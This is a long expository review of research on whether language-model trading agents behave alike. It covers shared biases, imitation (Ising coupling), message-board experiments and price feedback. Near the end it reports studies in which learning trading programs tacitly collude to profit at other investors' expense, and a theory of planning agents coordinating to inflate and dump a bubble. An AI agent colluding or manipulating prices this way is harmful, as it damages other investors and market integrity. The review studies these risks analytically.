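Private information is also one reason traders lean in different directions before they see what others do. Without it, the diversity of leanings, σ, is likely to be smaller. In the random-field Ising model, sudden flips begin at a coupling of about 1.25σ, so halving σ halves the influence agents must have on one another for a sudden flip to occur. The lack of private information therefore removes the best reason for copying but makes a market more sensitive to any copying that remains.

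Differences between agents can help prevent sudden flips even if they carry no information about value. Holdings and instructions that vary between agents reveal little about what a share is worth, but they widen the spread of agents' leanings toward buying or selling. A market of copies with very different owners might therefore price shares poorly but still be fairly resistant to flips. Random sampling also helps by adding noise to agents' choices.

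If agents ignore one another's trades, as most did in Hansen and Lee's experiment, J is close to zero, and agents that switch sides together should switch back when the news reverses. But developers can remove this protection. A trading app that tracked other people's orders and told its agents when to follow them would create a coupling that the base model doesn't have. In the experiment, a single sentence in the prompt created such a coupling in three of the four models.

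## How alike do language models trade?

The effect of shared models on a market depends heavily on ρ, the average correlation between two agents' orders. Several research groups have measured how similarly language models behave, but more often on quiz questions and forecasts than on trades.

How often two models agree is a poor guide to the danger, because models that agree push a price towards its true value when they are right and away from it when they are wrong. The table compares two imaginary pairs of models that predict whether each of many shares will rise or fall.

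| Pair of models | Each model is right | They agree | Both are wrong | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with independent errors | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0 |
| Less accurate, with shared errors | 60% | 80% | 30% | 0.58 |

These pairs agree almost equally often, but they differ in how often both models are wrong. The less accurate models are each wrong in 40% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 40% × 40% = 16% of cases, but they are both wrong in 30%. A researcher needs to know the right answers to make this comparison, and each model's accuracy alone is not enough. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on AI forecasting has focused on accuracy and neglected whether models err together.

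### Trading decisions in 64 market scenarios

Ross and colleagues measured trading most directly. They gave seven language models the same 64 scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

They then fitted a straight line relating each model's orders to the gap between price and true value, and subtracted the line's predictions to remove the model's response to mispricing. Suppose a model typically buys half a share more for every dollar by which the price falls short of true value. For a gap of $20, its line predicts an order for 10 shares. If the model buys 14, the remainder is +4. Two models have a high correlation if their remainders tend to have the same sign in the same scenarios. The seven models form 21 pairs.

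A single model's remainders had a variance of 0.021. Using the variance-floor formula, Ross and colleagues calculated that averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010. The ratio of these figures implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so in this part of their trading, averaging even a huge number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent models.

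More capable models were more alike. Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with Elo ratings, which come from people comparing models' answers. They predicted each pair's correlation from the two models' average score and whether the models came from the same company. This accounted for about half the variation between pairs (R² was 0.475 with Elo and 0.580 with MMLU-Pro). Only capability was a significant predictor, with either measure.

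The p-value of 0.001 overstates the evidence for the capability trend. The test treats the 21 pairs as separate observations, but each model appears in six of them. One erratic model would lower six correlations, and if it were also the least capable, it could produce much of the trend by itself. The effective sample size is closer to seven. A better test would shuffle the capability scores among the seven models and count how often the shuffled scores produce a trend at least as strong.

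Weaker models might also look more independent only because they are less consistent. An average of five answers still contains some random variation, which lowers a model's correlation with every other model. In a market with thousands of agents, this randomness would mostly cancel out, revealing any tendency that the weaker models share.

The result for shared companies is weaker still. An appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the analysis used only seven. Whichever model it left out, only three of the 21 pairs came from the same company, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. No pair was two copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't measure correlation within a model family.

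It is also unclear how much of the 0.48 is shared error. The straight line removes only the response to mispricing, so the remainder still includes sensible reactions to an analyst's opinion, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. The line may also fit badly in the same way for every model. For instance, if all the models stop increasing their orders once the gap is large, their remainders will match in those scenarios.

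The strongest model listed was Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models have since appeared, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. If the trend continues, these newer models should trade even more alike, but seven models are a weak basis for that forecast.

### Agreement in wrong answers

Much larger studies outside trading support the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Excluding questions that either model got right keeps two accurate models from looking similar merely because both know the answers.

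On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

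Here, sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points on the Stanford one. Effects this small would be easy to miss with three pairs, so the results of Ross and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues are compatible.

Models from different companies can still behave alike, though. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An investor who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

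*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure corrects for accuracy too, but uses the probability a model gives each possible answer as well as the model's final choice.

Part of this trend may come from the questions. A strong model gets few easy questions wrong, so most of its errors are on hard ones, and a hard question often has one especially tempting wrong answer. Some supposed errors are also correct answers that a flawed test marks wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of the models tested supposedly got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, partly because the test was flawed. As models improve, flawed questions make up a growing share of their remaining errors,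 and models that agree on the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. Nobody has shown how much of the trend these effects explain.

Kim and colleagues' method doesn't work for a choice between buying and selling, because two models that are both wrong must have made the same choice. Researchers instead have to compare how often both models are wrong with how often both would be wrong by chance, as in the table above.

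In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, bet in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was true. The errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Increasing the number of copies to 40 raised this only to about 1.5. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy answering alone (70.2%).

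The copies could see the market price, so some of this correlation might have come from following it. But when Begin and colleagues ran copies of the model separately, the correlation was still 0.59. Between models from four different families, it averaged 0.40, at which ten agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Guneet Kohli found a similar correlation, 0.39, for nine models judging pairs of sentences, but the tasks differ too much to treat this value as a general constant.

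Begin and colleagues also tested whether preference tuning makes models more alike, a question Ross and colleagues had left open. They used Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after this stage. Copies were already substantially correlated before tuning, at 0.56 for the smaller size and 0.47 for the larger, and tuning raised those correlations to 0.80 and 0.75.

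These numbers are probably higher than they would be for trading. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which models probably learned from similar text. The models were also small, and the right answers did not depend on prices or news.

### Forecasts of share prices

In *AI and Financial Fragility*, McClellan (2025) used a task closer to trading. Eight models developed in the United States, Canada, France and China predicted the prices of nine shares and two index funds at horizons from one day to one year. On average, the predictions of every pair of models were positively correlated. The lowest average correlation was 0.27, between Claude and Mistral, while GPT and DeepSeek had a median correlation of 1.0.

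McClellan deliberately did not measure accuracy, so this study can't separate shared error from shared accuracy. It also may not show that the models would trade alike. Each prompt included an earlier price, and the correlation formula uses predicted prices, so two models that repeated the earlier price would be perfectly correlated without giving anyone a reason to buy or sell. Correlations were strongest for one-day forecasts, where repeating the last price is a reasonable answer. The forecast dates were also in the past, so some of the actual prices may have been in the models' training data.

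Comparing forecasts with actual returns doesn't fully solve the problem. Most of a share's movement comes from news that nobody could have foreseen, and this surprise enters every forecaster's error. If returns have a standard deviation of 2% and two forecasters make unrelated guesses with a standard deviation of 0.3%, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.98, which isn't evidence of shared bias.

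A bias in one direction is easier to detect. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let models look up prices, indicators and news for S&P 500 companies and forecast returns over 1 to 126 trading days. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 each predicted a gain in about 69% of 396 tasks, GLM-5.3 in 70%, and two smaller models in 72% and 76%. Only 51% of the actual returns were positive.

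GPT-5.6 forecast the right direction in 78% of tasks. Together with the other figures, this implies that it predicted a gain for a share that fell in about 20% of tasks and made the opposite mistake in about 2%. For Claude Fable 5, the figures are about 19% and 1%. Nearly all the errors of both models were therefore in the same direction.

This shared optimism makes the two models' errors coincide. Both make their mistakes almost entirely on shares that fall, and each is wrong about roughly 40% of those. If their errors on falling shares were independent of each other, both models would be wrong in about 8% of all tasks, compared with 4.5% if their errors were unrelated across all tasks. Optimism alone would therefore produce an error correlation of about 0.2. The true figure could be higher, since the models may also be optimistic about the same shares, but Guo and colleagues did not measure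 correlations between models.

The experiment by Ross and colleagues could not have detected constant optimism of this kind. A fitted line absorbs any fixed tendency to buy, and a correlation does not depend on each model's average. If all seven models always bought ten shares too many, the remainders would be the same as if none did. This tendency is part of the common field, h, and shifts excess demand in every period without affecting ρ.

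Guo and colleagues used only tasks in which the available evidence pointed in the direction the share price later moved, so the models' accuracy and optimism might both differ on an ordinary day. Training the two smaller models on realised returns reduced the bias, lowering the proportion of predicted gains to 55% and 54%.

Language models forecast that recent price movements will continue. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave too much weight to recent performance, as people do. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) estimates that when a share's return last month was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast for next month was about 3.9 points higher. Agents with this bias would tend to buy the same recent winners and sell the same recent losers. Because returns over short periods tend to reverse, these shared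 trades are likely to be mistakes.

An invented news report allows a cleaner test than real returns, because the researcher decides whether the report is true. Wang and Saxena gave three models from different companies the fake press release that cut the value of the American company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. All three sold their whole position. But selling might still be a sensible policy if most such reports are true. An experimenter could settle this by mixing many different true and false reports in known proportions and measuring how often two models both sell on the false ones. That rate could then be compared with the product of their separate rates, which is the rate expected if the models erred independently.

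### Which models place the orders

Agents can choose not to trade, so the share of agents that run on each model doesn't determine the mix of orders. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) simulated markets with 15 agents over 25 rounds. Five agents ran on each of three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The agents had different goals and holdings, and had no information about which model the others used.

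In one experiment, a company announced layoffs. When the announcement gave only the facts, Mistral agents traded at 14% of their opportunities and placed 17.5% of the orders in that round. When it also explained the layoffs, they traded at 75% of opportunities and placed 57.4% of the orders. Mistral agents only bought, so the total across 30 markets went from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells. The agents and their starting positions were the same under both wordings.

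If each family acts as one and Mistral places 57.4% of the orders, the effective number of independent deciders falls from three to between 2.0 and 2.4, depending on how the other two families divide the rest. The formula should therefore use each family's share of orders at the time of the news, which may differ greatly from its share of accounts or of spending on AI.

The mix of models behind excess demand can also change while the total stays nearly the same, so someone watching only the total could miss the change. In a second experiment, a company issued new shares. Adding interpretation to a purely factual announcement raised Qwen's share of orders by 48 percentage points and lowered Llama's by 61. Sell orders still outnumbered buy orders by almost the same amount, 29 under one wording and 26 under the other, because the changes in different model families offset each other.

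Li and Bandyopadhyay also ran markets with a single model. After the interpretive version of the share announcement, agents in the all-Mistral markets only bought and agents in the all-Qwen markets only sold. Only four of the 30 markets that mixed the three model families had all their orders on one side. The families responded differently to the same news, so mixing them usually kept both buyers and sellers in the market. *Ex Machina*, a working paper on simulated withdrawals from a mutual fund, also reports that differences in belief among language-model investors weakened their coordination.

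Such disagreement may be less common among stronger models, if the trend with capability is real. One-sided orders also don't show that all the agents in a family agreed, since those that chose to wait placed no orders. These experiments provide little evidence about prices, because large standing orders kept the price almost fixed.

A larger, preregistered study of six new events confirmed that wording changes which models trade. Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. On average, this shifted 21% of trading decisions from some model families to others, and 14% when they repeated the study with different wording. The same families gained under both wordings in only three of the six events, so it would be hard to predict which model will dominate after a given piece of news.

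The comments affected buying much more consistently. Every model family traded less on average after reading the same comments, even though models often disagreed about what to do with a share. Net purchases fell in all six events under both wordings, and in the main study they dropped from about six shares per market to roughly none.

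## Do AI agents influence one another or only share a bias?

A high correlation between agents' trades could come from imitation (the coupling J) or from a shared bias (the common field h). Two research groups have tried to separate these causes in language models by controlling what each agent saw of the others and fitting J and h to the answers. One found very little influence between agents, and the other found a lot.

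### Estimating J and h from agents' answers

Take an agent with a few neighbours, and let k be the number of neighbours who chose +1 minus the number who chose −1. With k in place of the market average m, the Ising formula for an agent's choice becomes

ln[P(+1) / P(−1)] = 2(h + Jk)

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1. Both h and J include the factor β, because the researcher can't tell a strong pull from low noise using the answers alone. The researcher groups the answers by k, calculates the log-odds for each value of k and fits a straight line, a method called logistic regression. J is half the line's slope, and h is half its height at k = 0.

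Suppose agents with four neighbours buy 50% of the time when all four neighbours sell, 81% when the neighbours are evenly split, and 95% when all four buy. The log-odds of buying are then 0, 1.47 and 2.94. These fit the formula 2(h + Jk), where k is the number of neighbours buying minus the number selling, J is the strength of the neighbours' influence, and h is the agents' shared bias. The log-odds rise by 2.94 as k goes from −4 to 4, so J is about 0.18. They are 1.47 when k is 0, so h is about 0.74. Agents that ignored their neighbours would buy equally often in all three cases, and agents with no bias would buy half the time when their neighbours were evenly split.

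### Agents that see only their neighbours' answers

In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed copies of one small model on a square grid of up to 1,225 agents. Each agent held the answer "yes" or "no", and neither answer was correct or incorrect. A program repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it its four neighbours' answers and asked which answer it would like to have. In half the runs, De Nobili swapped the two words, so that a bias toward the word "yes" would shift the grid's answers in the opposite direction.

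The table gives the fitted values at low sampling temperature (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). The last column is about the search for a critical point.

| Model | Common field h | Coupling J | Pull of four agreeing neighbours (4J) | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 1.02 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2.7 | about 0 | about 0 | 1.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.3 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.01 |

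De Nobili concludes that the agents agreed because they shared a preference, and that their influence on one another contributed very little. The comparison behind this conclusion slightly understates that influence. For Llama, the bias h is eight times J, the pull of a single neighbour, but each agent has four neighbours, so their combined pull can reach half the strength of the bias. Even then, with these values, a Llama agent whose neighbours all say "no" says "yes" 94% of the time.

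The estimates of J are also less certain than those of h. Estimating how much neighbours influence an agent requires cases where the neighbours disagree with the bias, and the data contain few of these when nearly every agent says "yes".

The agreement fades as the sampling temperature rises, and the grid's average answer fluctuates most at an intermediate temperature. In the Ising model on a square grid, the height of this peak in fluctuations grows as the grid's side length to the power 1.75. Any system with the same kind of critical point should have the same exponent, whatever it is made of, but the three language models each had a different one.

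Phi-4-mini's exponent matches the Ising value exactly, but it can't have the same cause. At a critical point, influence passes from neighbour to neighbour across the whole grid, whereas Phi-4-mini's coupling was about zero. De Nobili calls the match a coincidence. The model's bias drops from 2.7 to almost nothing over a narrow range of temperatures, which produces a sharp peak. Over only four grid sizes, that peak happened to grow much as a magnet's would.

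That is probably not the full explanation, because with truly independent agents the peak would not grow. The calculation pools runs that use the original words with runs that use the swapped words. It therefore counts any steady difference between the two sets as fluctuation, and the contribution of that difference grows with the number of agents. For Mistral, the average answer was about 1.0 in one set and −0.5 in the other. This difference alone would give an exponent of 2 and a peak of roughly 64 to 77 on the largest grid, where De Nobili reports about 80. A similar but smaller difference, mixed with ordinary fluctuations, could have given Phi-4-mini almost any exponent between 0 and 2. So none of the three exponents is good evidence of a critical point.

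### Agents that exchange reasons

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated more than 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents. Each agent had a persona, such as a voter's profile or a solved maths problem that served as its expertise. The agents first answered a two-choice maths question or said whether they agreed with a political statement. Then, over eight rounds, they sent their neighbours two-sentence messages giving their answer and a reason, and answered again. The prompt grouped incoming messages by whether the agent tended to agree or disagree with their source.

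The researchers fitted a separate coupling for each kind of link. Their formula leaves out the factor of 2, so the table shows half their values for comparison with De Nobili's J.

| Model | Friendly link, maths | Unfriendly link, maths | Friendly link, politics | Unfriendly link, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
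| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

An agent moves strongly towards the answers of sources it has friendly links to, and usually slightly towards the answers of sources it has unfriendly links to, even though it supposedly disagrees with them. Because agents rarely move away from each other's answers, the communities usually drift towards consensus rather than splitting into two camps.

These agents had about 3.5 links each. If all the links were friendly, the critical point for a random network would be at a J of about 0.29, and even the weakest friendly coupling in the table is well above that. El and colleagues tested the real mixture of links by running their fitted model at different noise levels, which they call social temperatures. For every model and both types of question, opinions fluctuated most at a noise level above the fitted one. The communities are therefore below the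 critical temperature, where influence overcomes noise and weak opinions grow into firm ones. (With 32 agents this is a gradual change and not a sharp transition.)

The early majority didn't always prevail. In GPT-4o-mini and Qwen communities, up to 11–12% of clear majorities dissolved or changed sides. On maths questions, wrong majorities became right more often than the reverse. On those questions, agents with the correct answer also influenced their neighbours more, so the agents were responding to more than the number of neighbours who held each answer.

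Some of the fitted influence may be shared bias. If a model is biased towards one answer to a particular question, an agent and its neighbours will all tend to give that answer. The regression describes each question with only three numbers, so it can easily miss this bias and attribute its effect to the neighbours. But the bias would affect friendly and unfriendly links equally, so it can't explain the gap between them. The gap is large for GPT-4o-mini, Qwen and Llama, which is strong evidence that these agents influence one another. The evidence is weaker for Gemma.

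Discussion also strengthened some biases. The share of Llama's answers to the maths questions that used one of the two answer labels fell from 39% to 16% over the eight rounds, although each label was correct half the time. The share of Gemma communities with a right-leaning majority on political statements rose from 75% to 96%. This fits the Ising model, in which imitation amplifies a small bias.

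### Why the two experiments disagree

Llama 3.1 8B had a coupling of at most 0.35 on De Nobili's grid and about 1.0 to 1.2 on friendly links in the communities, so the base model is not the main reason for the difference. The agents had a similar number of neighbours in both experiments, but they read different material and answered different questions.

De Nobili's agents saw only answers, while the agents in the communities read reasons from sources that, according to the prompt, they tended to agree with. The personas also gave those agents different starting points, so there was more disagreement that messages could affect. De Nobili reports that changing the prompt can dramatically alter the balance between J and h. J therefore depends on the prompt as well as the base model, so a value measured with one prompt can't be assumed to hold for the same model in a market.

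The choice of questions probably matters even more. Before the experiment, El and colleagues asked every candidate question repeatedly and kept those on which the agents' answers varied most. They explain that if a model always gives the same answer, there is no variation for interaction to affect. This is a sensible way to study influence, but it removes the questions with a large h. For example, it would have excluded the question about an accounting investigation, because DeepSeek sold in every case.

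GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases after bad news, which corresponds to an h of about −0.6. By a rough calculation, a message from one trusted source in favor of holding, with a coupling of 1, would lower its chance of selling to 31%. For an agent with an h of about −3.5, the same message would lower the chance only from 99.9% to 99.3%. Influence between agents therefore matters most when the news alone doesn't push their model strongly toward one choice.

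Agents with separate owners usually see neither the answers nor the reasons of other agents, so they should have almost no direct influence on one another. When the news is clear-cut, such a market resembles De Nobili's grid, where a shared bias produced nearly all the agreement. It would become more like the other experiment if agents read one another's posts, or if a trading app showed them what other agents were buying and why. Agents running on newer models may still be open to this influence. El and colleagues studied a mixed community of 64 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their fitted model predicted about 80% of changes and non-changes of opinion on new questions, compared with about 50% when they left out the agents' influence on one another.

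### How large a group can agree

Both experiments gave agents only a few neighbours, but an app could show an agent what everyone else was doing. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) showed each agent the whole group's current opinions on a choice with no right answer, then asked for its own. For nearly all the models, the answers fitted the mean-field equation with no common field. The strength of imitation, relative to noise, depended on the model and mostly fell as the group grew.

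A majority forms when the strength is above 1. For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, the strength must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, or 3.5 for a group of 1,000. By this standard, Llama 3 70B could reach full agreement in groups of up to about 30 agents, GPT-4o up to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested. Informal human groups reach a limit at around 200 people. All these models are now old, but the limit rose steeply with capability, so these results give little reason to expect current models to fail to agree in large groups.

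A market can crash without unanimity. A group of 100 agents needs an imitation strength of 2.3 to reach full agreement, but at a strength of 2, 98% of its members are still on the same side, according to the mean-field equation. The limits on group size therefore offer little protection against one-sided trading.

### Trading agents that read each other's posts

*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to a real market than tests of opinions on arbitrary choices. The researchers gave 200 agents $100,000 each in simulated money to trade at live US prices for seven trading days in October 2026. The agents ran on Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each model, one group of ten agents worked in isolation, three other groups shared message boards, and agents in a fifth group could read one another's notes. Every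 agent managed its own account, and none was told to copy others or coordinate.

The isolated groups show how much agents can agree without any contact. All 50 Opus agents, isolated or not, bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, and 46 of them did so on the first day. Five isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second. A researcher who studied only the message boards might have mistaken this agreement for copying.

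The next table compares isolated and communicating groups. Shared holdings are the portion of two accounts' value held in the same investments, excluding SPY, a fund that tracks large US companies. A sale is in step if another member of the group sold the same stock within 30 minutes.

| Model | Shared holdings, isolated | Shared holdings, communicating | Sales in step, isolated | Sales in step, communicating |
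|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14% | 30–40% | 14% | 53–91% |
| Grok | 8% | 11–44% | 31% | 40–75% |
| Opus | 18% | 15–31% (boards only) | 53% | 62–71% |
| Sol | Mostly held SPY | Mostly held SPY | 34% | 60–83% |

Agents' holdings overlapped more in the DeepSeek and most of the Grok groups that communicated than in isolated groups, but not consistently in the Opus groups. In all 16 communicating groups, agents sold the same stock together more often than isolated agents did. Greater overlap explains part of this increase, because agents can sell the same stock together only if they both own it. It doesn't explain the increase in the Opus groups on the two collaborative boards, whose holdings overlapped slightly less than the isolated group's.

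The study had only one group for each combination of model and type of communication, a serious limitation. If agents influence one another strongly, an early chance event can send a whole group in one direction, and a second group under the same conditions might go in another. Fayaz and colleagues therefore describe the groups without ranking the types of communication.

The agents' start times provide a cleaner test of influence. Each morning, the platform started them in an order unrelated to their past results, so some saw another agent's new post before trading and others started too early to see it. Seeing the post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse an eight-word phrase from it. The estimated effect on trading the same stock in the same direction that morning was 2.4 points (95% interval −4.1 to 9.3), so a large immediate effect on trades is unlikely, but a moderate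 one is possible.

Influence over several days seems to have been stronger. On one Opus board, an agent proposed halving its holding of a semiconductor fund if the fund fell more than 2% behind the market while other sectors rose. Five other agents restated the rule within 80 minutes, and all ten had adopted it by the next trading day. All ten also moved their stop prices for TSMC, at which their shares would be sold automatically, to between $438 and $442, with eight choosing exactly $440.

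Once agents have copied a rule like this, each will sell when the price reaches $440, whether or not it can see the others. Closing the message board on the day of the fall would therefore come too late to stop them selling together. Agents can also share a rule without copying it from one another. Nine of the ten agents on another Opus board, the competitive one, wrote down the same trigger for a measure of credit risk, although nobody there had posted it.

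False information also spread between agents. A DeepSeek agent mistook a retrospective report on a March attack for news of a new one and used it to justify its energy holdings. Another agent repeated the claim within three minutes. A third agent checked the story and published a correction. The correction appeared in the first agent's view the next day, but that agent kept describing a new attack in its notes for the rest of the study.

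Influence can also push agents apart. In the Grok group that shared notes, at least five agents wrote that their colleagues' stocks were crowded or that they would not copy them, and the group's holdings stayed almost as varied as those of the isolated group. The note-sharing group had the highest return of all 20 groups, though seven days is too short to show much about skill. Shared holdings can hurt, as when every member of the Grok group on the board with direct requests held semiconductor stocks and together they lost $19,748 on them. The money was simulated, so none of these trades moved a price.

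### Telling agents to follow the majority

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an instruction can create herding. In the study, 32 agents traded five stocks using 2024 prices. Each agent followed either a technical style, based on past prices and volumes, or a fundamental style, based on company accounts. Every ten trading days, the agents learned how many others were using each style and could switch styles. Half of the agents had a persona inclined to follow the crowd.

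The researchers compared how popular the new style was when agents with and without this persona switched to it. The difference was statistically significant only for Qwen 2.5 72B (p = 0.04). For GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek, it was close to what chance would produce. The Qwen result is weak too, because with four models tested, there is about a 19% chance that at least one would reach significance by luck. The method can detect strong herding, since it gave a clear result for simple programmed traders with a herding rule.

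In this test, a general inclination to herd, written into a persona, changed the agents' behaviour very little. The agents may still have followed the majority, because all of them saw how popular each style was, and the test would have found no difference if those with and without the persona had followed the crowd equally. Hansen and Lee got a much larger effect by telling agents that following the herd was optimal at that moment. A developer could probably create herding more easily with a specific recommendation than with a personality.

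### Coordination that agents learn

Trading programs can also learn to act together through repeated experience, without copying one another. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn more. Each speculator has information about an asset's value. Trading heavily on it moves the price towards that value and leaves less profit for everyone, so the speculators earn more as a group if they all hold back. The programs learned to hold back, although nobody told them to and they could not communicate.

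Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens. When there is little random trading, the price reveals when a speculator trades too heavily. The programs learn to trade cautiously while prices look normal and aggressively after an unusual move, which removes the reward for trading more heavily than the others. When there is a lot of random trading, a program may try a large trade, lose money by bad luck and rarely try it again, even though it would be profitable on average. Programs that learn in the same way all become too cautious. In a presentation to a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) calls the first outcome "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

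The programs influence one another only when noise is low, and they do so through the price. The excessive caution is a shared bias, which each program learns from its own experience. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion when there is no agreement or intent. That objection is fair, but whatever the behaviour is called, prices reflect less information and trading becomes harder.

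Speculators that learn to coordinate profit at other investors' expense, while herding agents may all lose money by selling on a false report. Herding also makes orders larger and more one-sided, whereas coordinating speculators trade less on what they know, so prices respond too little to information. The Cont-Bouchaud and Ising-type models can't represent learned coordination because their traders neither earn profits nor learn from them. The result comes from simple learning programs, and it is unclear whether agents built on language models, whose weights usually stay fixed while they trade, would learn to coordinate.

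A more recent theory, in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes coordination that would look much more like herding. Speculators that plan ahead buy together to start a bubble, attract investors who buy because the price is rising, and then sell together. Trading records would show one-sided orders followed by a reversal, as they would after a correlated failure. An investigator could distinguish this coordination from a correlated failure by checking who made money, since the speculators profit by selling near the top. But the plan is hard to sustain, because once the bubble is large, each speculator can gain by selling before the others.

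## Price feedback: when shared behaviour calms a market and when it breaks it

The Cont-Bouchaud model and the basic Ising model leave out traders' reactions to price. When the price falls, selling lowers it further and buying raises it again, and both effects can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Trading with the trend

Suppose that N agents each sell b shares for every dollar the price has just fallen, and buy b shares for every dollar it has just risen. When bad news lowers the price by one dollar, they sell N × b shares. At a market depth of L, these sales lower the price by a further

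G = N × b / L

dollars. G is the feedback gain, the further price change that trading triggers per unit of initial price change. With 1,000 agents, b = 1.25 and a depth of 2,500 shares per dollar, G is 0.5. The first fall of one dollar leads to another of 50 cents, which leads to another of 25 cents, and so on. The falls add up to

1 + G + G² + G³ + … = 1 / (1 − G)

which is two dollars in this case. If each agent sells 2.25 shares per dollar instead, G is 0.9 and the one-dollar shock becomes a ten-dollar fall. At G = 1, every fall causes another of the same size, and the price keeps falling until the agents have nothing left to sell or someone else steps in to buy.

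If market depth stays the same, G grows in proportion to the number of agents. In a market where 1,000 agents double each shock, shocks would grow without limit if there were 2,000 agents. Imitation in the Ising model follows the same mathematics, with a multiplier of 1/(1 − βJ), but here the agents respond to the price and don't need to see one another's choices.

### Trading towards fair value

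Other traders estimate what a share is worth, buy when the price is below that value and sell when it is above. Suppose their combined orders in each round move the price by a fraction k of the gap between price and value. The remaining gap is then 1 − k times the old one. The table starts with a price $20 below value. A negative gap means the price has risen above value.

| k | Gap in successive rounds ($) | Result |
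|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20, 14, 9.8, 6.9 | Slow return |
| 1 | 20, 0 | Immediate return |
| 1.5 | 20, −10, 5, −2.5 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 20, −20, 20, −20 | Never settles |
| 2.5 | 20, −30, 45, −67.5 | Growing swings |

Like G, k equals the number of agents times the shares each one trades per dollar, divided by L. Adding agents therefore helps until k reaches 1 and does harm beyond that. Each agent's order might be sensible if it were the only one, but the price overshoots because all the agents place their orders before any has seen the others' effect on the price.

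An agent that sells its whole position can cause this kind of overshoot because it doesn't scale its order to the size of the news. Wang and Saxena simulated an 8% fall in true value, and the price overshot by roughly 10%. The overshoot was larger than the original gap, so k was slightly above 2. Other traders kept the swings from growing.

A market with both kinds of traders is stable only if G is below 1 and k is between 0 and 2(1 + G), assuming both react once per round. According to *The price dynamics of common trading strategies*, Beja and Goldman had similarly shown by 1980 that prices become unstable once trend followers make up a large enough share of the market. Trading only on value can also destabilise prices. In *Market force, ecology and evolution*, simple value strategies amplify random noise in prices, as trend following does, and both become unstable under the same condition.

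Below the point of instability, how far the price falls depends heavily on how quickly value traders respond. With G = 0.9 and a one-dollar shock, the price falls $1.66 before recovering if value traders close 30% of the gap in each round, and $4 if they close only 3%. Agents that react within minutes are therefore more dangerous in a market where value traders take hours.

### Correlation does not measure feedback

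The b in the formula for G is an average over all the agents. If 600 of 1,000 agents sell two shares for every dollar the price falls and the other 400 buy two, the average response is to sell 0.4 shares per dollar. At a depth of 2,500, G is then 0.16, and a shock grows by about a fifth. If all 1,000 share a base model that leads them to sell two shares per dollar, G is 0.8 and the shock grows to five times its original size. Shared training can therefore be dangerous simply because it removes the agents that would have traded the other way.

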